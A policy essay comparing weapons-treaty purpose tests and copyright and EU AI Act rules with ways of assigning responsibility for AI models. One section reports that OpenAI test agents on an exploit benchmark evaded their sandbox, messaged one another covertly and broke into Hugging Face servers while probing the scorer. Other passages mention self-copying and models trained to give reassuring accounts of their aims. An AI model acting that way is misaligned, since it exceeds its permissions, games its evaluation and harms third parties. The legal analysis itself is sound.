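The recipient of a model is probably the best evidence of the developer's purpose. If a developer gives a model without safeguards to an institute it knows is working on nerve agents, very few peaceful explanations remain. An open release, which lets anyone download the weights, is much weaker evidence because the developer has not chosen who gets them.

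Specialised training data can be nearly as revealing. The presence of ordinary chemistry textbooks indicates nothing, because general-purpose AI models are trained on them. A collection of data on what makes viruses deadly or contagious would be more suspicious. *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*, from the University of Cambridge, reports the US National Academies' view that the datasets needed to train a model to modify or create pathogens were not known to exist. That view may already be out of date, since by August 2026 diplomats were discussing reports of viruses designed with AI. Where such data are rare, anybody assembling them should be able to explain why, and a vaccine developer might well have a good explanation.

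Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a narrow task. It resembles the design of a gas shell, because the developer's choice remains in the product. It is strong evidence that somebody wanted the capability but weaker evidence of why. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals made a drug-discovery model favour toxicity to show at a conference that it could be done. The time and effort spent help to distinguish demonstrations from weapons work. A demonstration may take an afternoon, so a team that spends a year improving the nerve agents its model designs needs a better reason than showing that it can be done.

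Removing a model's safeguards in a laboratory is weak evidence of a prohibited purpose. OpenAI used fewer safeguards in its July tests than in its public products, and testers generally have to do this because they learn little about what a model could do if it refuses every dangerous request. A developer would find it much harder to explain selling the same model to strangers.

Scale is the closest counterpart to quantity, but it is the least useful sign of purpose. Several tonnes of sarin are hard to explain, while a million copies of a model may only mean that it is popular. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments, which is not too many for a large test. Scale becomes informative when the holder has stated a specific purpose. For example, a firm that says it is checking its own network for weaknesses has no need to probe ten thousand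 networks belonging to other people.

*The INTENT Framework* (2025), a paper on the biological convention, addresses a similar problem. It keeps the treaty's definition of a weapon and adds indicators of technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. Oversight and negligence are evidence of how careful an institution is, but a careless laboratory may not want a weapon. Poor scores on these two indicators are a good reason to ask questions, but they should not count as proof of a prohibited purpose.

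### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July break-in shows how much harm can happen without a prohibited purpose. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some were impossible. The agents were supposed to work without access to the internet or to one another, but some that were stuck got around both restrictions.

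Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data.

OpenAI would pass a purpose test modelled on the one for chemical weapons. It ran the tests to learn what its models could do and which safeguards they needed, and a model with hacking skills and reduced safeguards fits that purpose. OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as an example of "dangerous actions that no human directed". Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging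 Face systems, companies say*. His company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. The lack of human direction would also be a problem for prosecutors, since computer crime laws generally require a person who knowingly gained access.

Looking for a purpose in the agents themselves would not help either, even if a treaty said that software can have purposes, which is contested. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the models were acting only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and wanting to pass a test is not hostile. Fortune described the agents as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed that it would check how they had obtained the hidden data.

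The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' step-by-step reasoning, far more evidence of motive than anyone has for the people who dropped chlorine on Douma. But they had only six days at OpenAI's offices and left much of the analysis to AI tools that they say are often unreliable. Their account of the motive could be wrong in places, though neither explanation would make the purpose hostile.

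A ban on conduct would apply regardless of motive. If an agreement barred AI systems from entering a computer without the owner's permission, the agents would have broken it when they ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Some of them had noted in their reasoning that the target was probably outside their task. No court can punish the agents, so the rule would have to make the people who run a system responsible for preventing break-ins.

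Drafters would then have to decide how strict to make the rule. Under the strictest version, a company would be in breach even if it had taken every sensible precaution. A negligence rule would require proof of carelessness, and there is some evidence of carelessness in this case. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. By OpenAI's own account, one of its teams saw agents posting messages and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed.

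The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves accidents to other laws. If a valve fails at a waterworks and chlorine drifts over a town, people may die, but nobody has used a chemical weapon. Governments could likewise leave AI accidents to ordinary safety rules. But a treaty limited to what people intend would not cover some of the behaviour that campaigners for AI red lines most want to prevent, such as a system copying itself without approval.

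Drafters also have to be able to define the prohibited conduct. Break-ins are fairly easy to define, because the owner either gave permission or did not. The agents' secret messages are harder, because OpenAI sells systems in which agents cooperate, and a ban on messages between agents would outlaw these ordinary products. The rule would have to cover only channels that the operator had not authorised, and operators would need to record which ones they had authorised.

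### A model built to design a nerve agent

The existing conventions may already cover some AI models. Suppose a government's weapons laboratory trains a model only to design new nerve agents. Any agent the laboratory then made for use as a weapon would be illegal, but the model's legal status is less clear.

The model is probably not a chemical weapon. The OPCW's definition covers equipment only if it was designed for use "directly in connection with the employment" of chemical munitions. Software that controlled the release of gas from a drone might qualify, but a design model is used long before anyone fires a shell. The model is not a precursor either, because a precursor has to be a chemical reactant.

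A program that proposes molecules does not fit the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a production facility, which covers equipment for the final stage of production, where the chemical itself would be present. A program that runs the reactor might count as part of that equipment. The Biological Weapons Convention's clause on hardware has much the same limit.

The bans on activities are more promising. *Article I General Obligations*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lists duties never to "develop" chemical weapons and never to engage in military preparations to use them. Designing a nerve agent for an army is normally part of developing a weapon, so the laboratory would probably be in breach before it made any. The government could reply that it was only doing research, which is a permitted purpose. Inspectors would have trouble disproving this, because there would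 be no chemical whose type and quantity they could check.

Article I also forbids parties to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits. A government that gave the model to a terrorist group planning a gas attack would clearly violate this. The biological convention's assistance clause is narrower. It mentions only help to states, groups of states and international organizations, although a separate ban on transferring weapons covers any recipient.

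The case for applying the assistance clause to general-purpose AI models is much weaker. A poisoner may get useful answers from a public chatbot, but the developer does not know about the plan or want it to succeed. If "in any way" covered such help, it would also cover the publishers of chemistry textbooks.

Because of the gap in the definitions, the treaty appears not to require a state to destroy the design model. A state that admitted the whole programme could apparently destroy its nerve agents and keep the model that designed them.

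Experts disagree about whether the biological convention's definition needs to change. *The INTENT Framework* calls it resilient and future-proof, and says the treaty's main weakness is that intent is hard to prove. *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), a paper written for a biosecurity competition, argues that technology is outpacing the definition and leaving an "accountability vacuum". It would extend the convention to cover infrastructure damage and "cyber-biothreats". *¿Cuál será el impacto de la IA en el tratado*, an article on the Argentine university site FIE UNDEF, warns that weapons designed with AI may look so unfamiliar that people question whether the convention covers them.

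The definition in Article I of the biological convention is stronger than critics suggest. It already covers an unfamiliar virus or a microbe bred to corrode pipelines. Critics have a better case that it doesn't cover design software or attacks that involve no organism or toxin, such as hacking a vaccine plant. A separate agreement might be a wiser way to deal with these, since reopening the treaty's text could weaken the parts that work.

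The OPCW has not settled whether a design model can break the chemical weapons treaty. Its advisory group on AI published its report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in March. According to the group's slides, OPCW's *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it assessed AI only from a scientific and technical perspective and left political considerations to the director-general and the member states. The states would have to agree on an answer, perhaps through an understanding like the one on aerosols in 2021.

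### Published comparisons with chemical weapons control

Researchers who compare AI with weapons have more often looked to nuclear arms. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. A common objection is that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is useful across the whole economy. Hatz replies that a comparison can be valuable even when the technologies differ, because it can show which policies will not transfer. The objection applies less to chemical weapons control, since the chemical industry also supplies most of the economy and enforcing the convention means distinguishing a few weapons from the industry's other products.

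*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies both conventions alongside nuclear treaties and export controls. It concludes that an AI agreement would need strong verification and a way to adapt to new technology. The Soviet germ programme supports the point about verification. But the paper describes the chemical treaty as banning chemical weapons "except for limited uses such as medical or research purposes", which reverses the treaty's definition. AI drafters who followed this summary would list forbidden systems and then add exceptions, losing the treaty's protection against unlisted weapons.

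Al Ramiah and colleagues claim, more questionably, that "chemical weapons themselves are not dual-use", although many of the ingredients and factories are. This is true of a gas shell and nearly true of sarin. It is also true by definition in one sense, because a chemical properly held for a permitted purpose is not a weapon. But it is misleading about chlorine, which can be used as a weapon without being turned into anything else. General-purpose AI models are more like chlorine than sarin, because the same model can be used for both harmful and useful work.

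They also compare computing power with the ingredients of chemical weapons, and propose tracking chips as the OPCW tracks scheduled chemicals. The comparison is partly useful, because advanced chips are physical goods that inspectors can count. Making a tonne of nerve agent uses up a predictable amount of particular ingredients, so a missing shipment can point to a particular weapon. But chips are not used up, and the same ones can train a translation model one month and a weapons model the next. Counting chips would help to show who could train a powerful model, but inspectors would need other evidence to find out what the model was for.

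## Whose purpose counts when an AI model can serve many uses

The people who build, adapt, run and use an AI model may have different purposes, and the Chemical Weapons Convention gives little guidance on whose should count. The treaty text published by the OPCW exempts chemicals "where intended" for permitted purposes, without specifying whose intent matters.

### Who intends, in the chemical weapons ban

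The Chemical Weapons Convention is most naturally read as making the holder's intention count. This works well for chemicals because usually only one person or firm has a given drum of a chemical, and anyone else who wants to use it as a poison has to obtain it first. But the convention binds states, so in a dispute between governments the holder's intention matters mainly if the state shares it.

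The general rules of state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission codified in 2001, determine when a person's intention counts as the state's. A state is responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders. It is also responsible for private people who act on its instructions or under its control. A general's intention in ordering a chlorine attack is therefore the state's, unlike that of a farmer who poisons his neighbour.

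Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to prohibit people and companies, in national law, from doing what the treaty forbids. *When is a Chemical Weapon Not a Chemical Weapon?* (Sellers, 2017) describes the difficulties that follow when criminal courts use a definition designed for states to try individuals.

British lawmakers filled the gap by specifying whose intention counts. Under section 2 of the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, an object is not a chemical weapon if the person who makes, holds or transfers it does so "with the intention that the object will be used only for permitted purposes". The same flask can therefore be a weapon when one person sells it but not when another buys it. Courts must consider types and quantities, but only as evidence of intention, whereas the treaty makes them a separate condition. A British chemist who sincerely intended a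 poison for research, but held far more than the research required, might be acquitted, although a state in the same position would breach the treaty.

The act also gives a defence to someone accused of using, possessing or transferring a chemical weapon if he can prove that he had no reason to suspect what it was, or that he told the authorities as soon as he reasonably could. People who develop or produce the weapon do not get this defence. A similar rule would be harsh on AI developers, who often find out what a model can do only after they have trained it.

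The word "only" would be even harsher. A chemist who sells one flask to a colleague can honestly intend that nobody will misuse it, but a company with a hundred million users knows that some of them will try to misuse its model.

Other national laws specify whose purpose counts in different ways, or not at all. The *Biological Weapons Act 1974* copies the biological treaty's phrase about types and quantities with "no justification" for peaceful purposes, without specifying whose justification it means. The American law on chemical weapons, in Justia's copy, exempts any "military purpose of the United States" unrelated to using chemical weapons, so another country's army could not rely on that exemption.

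### The state

The state's purpose is the obvious one to use in a treaty, because states sign treaties and a government can divide a project into pieces of work that look harmless separately. If a defence ministry hires one firm to collect data on toxic chemicals, a second to train a model on the data and a third to remove the model's safeguards, none of the firms may know that the ministry wants a nerve agent. Judging the project by the ministry's purpose stops the ministry from evading a ban by dividing the work.

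Private companies build most of the leading AI models, and their governments may have no particular purpose for them. A test based only on the state's purpose would miss a company that sold a weapons-design model to anyone who could pay. It would also tempt governments to work through companies that seem independent. Accusers would then have to prove that officials had instructed or controlled the company, which usually requires intelligence that governments are reluctant to publish.

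### The developer, and what it claims

A developer chooses the training data, the safeguards and the first customers. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, so officials could plausibly check all of them.

The European Union's main law on AI, the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), relies heavily on what the developer declares. *Article 3*, as reproduced by the European Commission, defines "intended purpose" as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Regulators look for the purpose in the provider's instructions, sales materials and statements, and technical documentation, so they don't have to guess what anybody was thinking.

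This method comes from product safety law. Bertuzzi (2025) observes in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that it fits general-purpose AI systems poorly. The act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications. Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance suggests that the provider of a general-purpose system could argue that it never designed the system for such a use, and that failing to prevent a use is different from intending it. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* adds that the provider would lose this argument if its own documents mentioned the high-risk use.

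Providers therefore have a reason to keep such uses out of their documents. Bertuzzi reported in January 2025 that some were already excluding high-risk uses from their acceptable use policies to reduce their legal exposure. An exclusion may be sincere, and enforcing it makes misuse harder, but a company that never enforces it is only relabelling its product, as sellers of stimulants do when they mark packets "not for human consumption".

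The AI Act partly corrects for this with a second concept, "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This means a use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Suppose a company sells software that advises nurses on which patients to treat first, and tired nurses start following its advice without checking. The intended purpose is still to give advice, but the company has to consider this misuse when it assesses and reduces the software's risks.

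Developers should have a duty to take care when they can foresee misuse, but foreseeable misuse is a bad basis for a ban. Any developer of a capable chemistry model can foresee that a poisoner might try to use it, so a ban on every model with a foreseeable misuse would allow very few models.

### Looking past the developer's claims

Courts can also infer a purpose from a product's design, its marketing and what the supplier knew. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) starts with design. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) lists "misuse of devices" among the convention's nine offences.

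Article 6 makes it an offence to produce, sell or distribute a device or program "designed or adapted primarily" for crimes such as breaking into a computer or intercepting its data. Prosecutors must prove this primary purpose, and also that the supplier acted without right and intended somebody to use the tool for such a crime. The drafters considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but concluded that exclusive design would be almost impossible to prove. A rule covering every tool that a criminal might use would have included most ordinary software.

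Article 6 protects work that is not meant for crime, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". Security firms need this exception because they break into their clients' networks, with permission, to find weaknesses. Investigators can check whether the owner gave permission, so the exception is harder to abuse than one for anyone who claims to be doing research. The article also lets countries criminalize possession only when a person has several such tools, which is roughly similar to how quantity matters under the chemical treaty.

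A general-purpose AI model would normally fall outside Article 6, however good it was at hacking, because nobody designed it primarily for crime. But a copy that someone had trained further to steal passwords might well be "adapted primarily" for crime. The word "primarily" also gives sellers a reason to add lawful features until the criminal one looks minor.

American courts have examined companies' marketing and knowledge more closely in copyright cases where customers copied films and music. In 1984 the Supreme Court considered Sony's Betamax video recorder. Its owners could make illegal copies of television programmes, but they could also lawfully record a programme to watch later. A lower court had found that infringement was the machine's most conspicuous or major use. The Supreme Court still ruled for Sony, because the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

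That seemed to give nearly complete protection to any product with a legitimate use. In 2005 two companies with free file-sharing software, Grokster and StreamCast, relied on it. Some people used the software to share works that are free to copy, such as Shakespeare's, but a statistician hired by the film studios found that almost 90 per cent of the files available on one network were copyrighted. The Court unanimously declined to protect the companies, because there was other evidence that they wanted people to use the software to infringe copyright.

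FindLaw's copy of the judgment describes that evidence. Both companies had tried to attract users of Napster, which copyright owners had sued. In one draft advertisement, StreamCast asked where Napster's users had gone "when the lights went off". Neither company tried to filter out copyrighted files. Both sold advertising, so they earned more as people downloaded more. The justices noted that the advertising revenue alone would not have shown an unlawful purpose, but that it confirmed what the marketing suggested.

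The US Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al.* (2026) shows that a provider's knowledge of misuse counts for little without such encouragement. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. In roughly two years it received 163,148 notices that someone had used its connections to infringe copyright. Sony pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, while disconnecting hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement identified. A jury had awarded the music companies $1 billion.

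All nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a copyright owner can prove the necessary intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. A provider's knowledge that some customers will infringe is not enough.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but thought knowledge can sometimes prove intent. If a man hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot someone, the law may treat him as having intended to help. She did not think Cox had this kind of knowledge, because a notice identified the connection but not its user. But she objected that under the majority's rule, a provider could sell a connection without liability to a customer who said a rival had cut him off because of years of piracy.

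In *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability In Cox* (2026), a note addressed partly to AI companies, the law firm Arnold & Porter expects the ruling to have profound implications for online businesses. If an AI treaty borrowed the Supreme Court majority's test, developers of general-purpose AI models would almost never fail it, because their models always have substantial lawful uses and sensible companies don't advertise help with nerve agents.

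Sotomayor's approach suits AI better. A company that runs a model on its own servers can often see a particular customer explain a plan and ask for help with it, which Cox could not. If its staff read the conversation and keep the account open, a court could reasonably infer that they meant to help. But companies can get around a knowledge test by avoiding learning what their customers plan. A treaty could address this with the British act's "reason to suspect" or the American export rule against self-blinding.

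The copyright cases are only a loose guide for treaty drafters. The majority was reluctant to extend a liability that Congress had not written into the statute, but treaty drafters would be writing the rule. They could also reasonably require more of a company whose product might help to kill people than of one whose customers share songs.

### Whoever modifies the model

The person who fine-tunes a model often has a clearer purpose than its original developer. Article 25 of the AI Act reflects this. If someone changes the intended purpose of a system already on the market, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk, that person replaces the original provider as the provider of the changed system. The original provider must normally still cooperate and share information, but not if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. This gives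 companies another reason to write exclusions into their documents.

The rule puts the duties on the person who made the relevant choice. But it depends on recognizing a change of purpose, and the size of a modification is a poor guide to its danger. As a rough threshold, Commission guidelines from 2025 treat a company that modifies a general-purpose AI model as its provider if the change takes more than a third of the computing used for the original training. Removing a model's refusals may take a tiny fraction of that. The threshold is reasonable for deciding who must write a technical manual, but far too high for a ban on weapons work.

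People who modify a model can also split the work. Instead of publishing a changed model, a group could publish an adapter, a small file of adjustments that does nothing until somebody combines it with the original. The group would claim to have released only a harmless file, and the person who combined the two could claim to have designed nothing. The Chemical Weapons Convention addressed a similar problem by treating each component of a binary munition as a chemical weapon. An AI treaty could likewise prohibit adapters whose only plausible function is to help with prohibited work.

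### The deployer and the user

Under the AI Act, a deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. A hospital that gives its doctors an AI assistant is a deployer. The hospital's purpose is usually easier to establish than the developer's, because the hospital has a particular job for the system, a budget and a set of staff accounts. It can also suspend an account or limit what the system may do.

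Even so, a deployer may not know what happens inside its own organization. Monitoring every conversation would be expensive, and some would include confidential patient information or legal advice. A deployer that wants deniability can keep no records. A treaty that relied on the deployer's purpose would therefore have to require a minimum level of record-keeping, as the chemical convention does for factories that handle scheduled chemicals.

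The user is closest to the harm, and criminal courts routinely judge users by their purposes. Courts do not always agree on which purposes are peaceful, even when their national laws implement the same treaty. In 2015 a 16-year-old boy in Greater Manchester stood trial for trying to buy 10 milligrams of abrin, a plant toxin. His lawyers argued that he had wanted it to end his own life, which was not a hostile purpose. According to Arms Control Law's *On suicide, riot control and ‘other peaceful purposes’ under the BTWC* (2015), the judge rejected the argument because he considered suicide an act of violence. The negotiators of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC) had been contrasting peace with war. Arms Control Law points out that on the judge's reading, a ship's crew using pepper spray against pirates might violate the convention, since the spray involves a toxin.

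Carol Bond, a trained biochemist, tried to poison another woman with chemicals she stole from her employer or bought online. She argued that "peaceful" in the chemical weapons statute meant "not warlike", but Sellers reports that this argument failed. The US Supreme Court still ruled in 2014 that prosecutors could not use the statute for such a minor local crime. A man named Le, convicted under the separate biological weapons law after trying to buy ricin, later relied on that ruling, but an appeals court upheld his conviction, according to Patterson Belknap's *Circuit Affirms Conviction Under Biological Weapons Act*.

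If an AI treaty left national courts to judge users' purposes, similar disagreements would be likely. A more serious objection is that users' purposes can't determine whether a company may build or release a model, because the model has no users yet. Users can also hide their purposes. A poisoner may claim to be a toxicologist, or spread his questions over several accounts so that each looks innocent.

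### The system's own goal

AI agents sometimes do harmful things that nobody asked for, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. Even if no person had a prohibited purpose, the AI Act does not make a provider's guilt depend on the system's own objectives. The act's definition of an AI system does mention "explicit or implicit objectives", and a recital acknowledges that these may differ from the system's intended purpose.

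This caution seems right. Researchers can read an agent's written reasoning and test its behavior in different situations, but they still disagree about when such evidence justifies attributing a goal to it. If a model's goal could be grounds for finding a breach, the people who ran the model would have the obvious excuse that the goal was the model's and not theirs. Developers could even train a model to describe its aims in reassuring terms without changing what it does.

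A model's apparent goal is more useful as a warning to its developer than as a purpose in its own right. If tests suggest that a model tries to copy itself to other computers, the developer has reason to expect that behaviour again. Anyone judging a later release could then ask what the developer did about the warning, without having to decide whether the model really wanted anything.

### One model in four pairs of hands

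Suppose a treaty bans AI models "where intended" for poisoning people. A company releases a general-purpose model with open weights, under a licence that forbids weapons work. A contractor fine-tunes a copy on records from poison control centres and removes most of its refusals, because doctors need frank answers about lethal doses. A national health agency gives 400 employees access to the copy to help hospitals identify unknown poisons. One employee plans to kill his brother-in-law and asks the model which poison a hospital would be least likely to detect.

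If the state's purpose counts, there is no breach, because the state wanted to treat poisoning victims and the employee was acting privately. There would be a breach if his superiors had told him to find a poison for use on a dissident. In either case, the state must have and enforce a law against what he did.

The developer also passes. Its licence states a lawful purpose, and nothing in the model's design or marketing suggests another. The developer could foresee that somebody would misuse an open model, but it knew nothing about this employee. Even on Sotomayor's view of intent, it would be too far removed from the employee, like a manufacturer that sells guns to distributors it does not control.

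The contractor trained a model on poisons and removed the model's safeguards. Both steps look worse out of context, but they fit the job, and an inspector who saw the contract would probably be satisfied. The contractor would have much more to explain if it had sold the same copy of the model to private detectives.

The agency had a good purpose too, but it may have been careless. If only 30 of the 400 employees ever answer calls from hospitals, the agency gave out far more access than its purpose required. This resembles holding more of a chemical than the job requires, and an inspector could count the excess.

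The employee is the only person with a prohibited purpose. His question alone would not prove it, because a toxicologist might ask the same thing to improve hospital tests. Investigators would need more evidence, such as an order for the poison. The system shows no sign of a separate goal, since it answered the kind of question the contractor had trained it to answer.

### Three ways to combine the answers

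If any actor's prohibited purpose were enough, the employee's purpose would make the model a banned weapon. It is not clear what would happen next. Other people may hold thousands of copies of the original weights, most of them for harmless reasons, and destroying the agency's copy would deprive hospitals of a useful service. The rule would also let a malicious person outlaw a competitor's product by misusing it.

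If the main purpose decided the matter, the model would not be prohibited. Suppose the agency's copy had answered 10,000 questions and three of them were for the employee's plan. Then 99.97 per cent of its use would be lawful. But under this test, a government could hide weapons work by running it on a busy public service. Counting harm instead of questions would give more weight to the murder, but officials would then have to compare one planned death with an unknown number of patients saved.

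Making each actor answer for what it controls gives the most sensible result in this case:

| Actor | What it controls | What it could answer for |
|---|---|---|
| State | National law and its own officials | Having no effective ban, or ordering officials to break it |
| Developer | Training, testing and the decision to release | Releasing the weights despite test results that showed a serious danger |
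| Contractor | Fine-tuning and delivery | Removing more safeguards than the job needed, or supplying the wrong customer |
| Agency | Accounts, records and supervision | Giving access to people who did not need it, or ignoring warnings |
| Employee | His own questions and actions | Planning the murder |

Only the employee would be guilty of intending to poison anyone. The others could be at fault for carelessness, which calls for different duties and lighter penalties. The system does not appear in the table because the people who train and run it are responsible for its behaviour.

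This approach has a serious weakness with open weights. Once a developer has published them, it cannot cut off a user or withdraw the model, so it could claim that it has no control and therefore no responsibility. A company that kept its model on its own servers would then have more duties than one that gave it to everybody. The rule should therefore base a developer's responsibility on its decision to release the weights and what it knew or had reason to suspect at the time. Developers would rightly object that they cannot predict every modification, but they can test how easily somebody could remove the safeguards.

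Dividing responsibility also makes it easier to split a weapons project among contractors. A duty to ask what the work is for would help with honest contractors, but for a secret state programme, inspectors would still have to consider the purpose of whoever combined the parts.

British law on chemical weapons separates a person's guilt from the decision to destroy an object. Section 2 of the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* judges each accused person by his own intention, while section 10 uses the intention of the person in possession to decide whether officials may have an object destroyed. An AI treaty could do the same. A model copy in a weapons laboratory would be unlawful because of the laboratory's purpose, even if the contractor who built it had been deceived. If an employee of a health agency intended to use its copy for weapons, he could go to prison and the agency could keep the copy.

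## Purpose tests and lists in existing AI law

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on lists rather than purpose tests. Article 5 lists banned practices, and Annex III lists uses that are lawful but carry heavy duties. Some entries mention a purpose, but neither list ends in a catch-all. In the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a purpose test defines the ban and lists add duties.

### The practices in Article 5

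Article 5 originally contained eight bans, which have applied since 2 February 2025. Their wording depends on different things:

| Banned practice | What the wording depends on |
|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Objective or effect |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | Objective or effect |
| Social scoring | Effect, such as unjustified bad treatment |
| Predicting crime from profiling or personality alone | Purpose and method |
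| Building face databases by untargeted scraping | Method |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Place, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting people by their faces or other biometric data | What the system infers, such as race or religion |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Purpose, with exceptions such as finding missing people |

A company that sold a model for designing nerve agents would not break Article 5, because no entry concerns weapons, though other laws would probably cover the sale. The list leaves such gaps, but it lets companies find out fairly easily which practices to avoid. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic chapter on the article, points out that the legislators assessed the risks in advance rather than leaving others to assess them case by case.

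A purpose test also limits the scope of the whole act, which does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government could try to use this exemption by relabelling a system for monitoring its critics as a national security tool. But because the use must be "exclusively" for those purposes, the exemption ends if the ordinary police start using the system too.

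### Proving an objective or an effect

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* describes a ban on manipulation that covers systems using subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

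Suppose a lender's chatbot falsely tells customers that an offer expires in five minutes, and some of them take out loans they cannot repay. An email in which a manager asked for the false deadline would be strong evidence of the objective. Without one, a regulator could compare customers who saw the deadline with similar customers who did not. If those who saw it borrowed much more, that would be good evidence of the effect. Under the act's recitals, which explain its articles, the company need not have intended the harm.

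Relabelling is much less useful against this wording, since the lender gains little by claiming that it only wanted to keep customers interested. The word "purposefully" may still be a problem if a system learned manipulative techniques in training that nobody asked for.

The European Commission published guidelines on Article 5 in February 2025. According to *Prohibited practices*, by Germany's telecoms and network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the guidelines are not binding and each case needs its own assessment. *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans broadly and not to allow "undue circumvention". On that approach, the ban would probably cover the system that learned on its own to manipulate.

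The law firm illustrates circumvention with the ban on "untargeted" scraping of faces. If circumvention were allowed, a company could split the work into millions of searches for named people and end up with much the same database.

The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, explains that under the guidelines the ban on crime prediction applies only if three conditions all hold. Somebody must sell the system, put it into service for the specific purpose of predicting crime, or use it. The system must assess the risk that a person will commit an offence. It must also base that assessment solely on profiling or personality traits. A tool that only supports a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime is classed as high-risk instead of banned.

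Suppose a police force ranks 5,000 residents by how likely they are to commit burglary, using their age, address and debts. This breaks the ban. The supplier then adds whether police have ever stopped the resident near a burglary, and claims that the score no longer depends "solely" on profiling. If the new fact moves only a dozen people in the ranking, the score still depends almost entirely on profiling, and a regulator who follows the guidelines should treat the system as banned. If it accounts for half of each score, the supplier has a much better argument. The supplier's description would be the same in both cases, so the regulator would have to test the system to tell them apart.

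### Changing the lists

The Commission must review the list of banned practices every year, but only the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can pass the new law needed to change it. Annex III is easier to amend. It names eight areas, including employment, education, policing and migration, and specifies high-risk uses within each. The Commission can itself add a use that is at least as risky as those already listed, and it can also modify or remove entries.

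The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, sets out the current safeguards on this power. A change takes effect only if neither institution objects within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time. Either can also revoke the power. As with the technical procedure for the chemical schedules, an uncontested change does not require reopening the main text.

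Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, defended the arrangement to Euronews, saying that legislation is much slower than innovation. But the Commission can add uses only within the eight areas, so this power helps against substitution within an area and does little about harm elsewhere. AI companions for lonely people, for instance, fit none of the areas well, so covering them as a group would probably take a new law.

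Providers can also argue that a listed system is exempt. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. To qualify, a company could describe software that ranks job applicants as software that sorts files. The act limits such relabelling by denying the exemption to any system that profiles people. A provider that claims the exemption must also document its reasoning, register the system and show the assessment to authorities on request.

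Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) predicts that the exemption will be narrower than many providers anticipate. Nobody has much experience of it yet, because the Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### The 2026 ban on intimate imagery and child abuse material

The Omnibus also added two bans to Article 5. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. The bans followed an international outcry after Grok, the chatbot on X, briefly let users create sexualized images of real people, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarizes a report by Politico.

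Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban. The Council added one in its negotiating position of March 2026, and Parliament included a similar ban on non-consensual intimate content. The law entered into force on 27 July, and the bans have applied since 2 December, about nine months after the Council's text. States took far longer to list the Salisbury Novichok. The legislators were quick partly because they already had a bill to amend.

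The bans depend on purpose, capability and missing safeguards, in different combinations for different people. A provider may not put a system on the market if generating the material is its intended purpose, which the act judges from the provider's own documents and marketing. A provider is also in breach if two things are true of its system:

1. The system's design, training or capabilities make such output "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical modification.
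2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably and to correct misuse.

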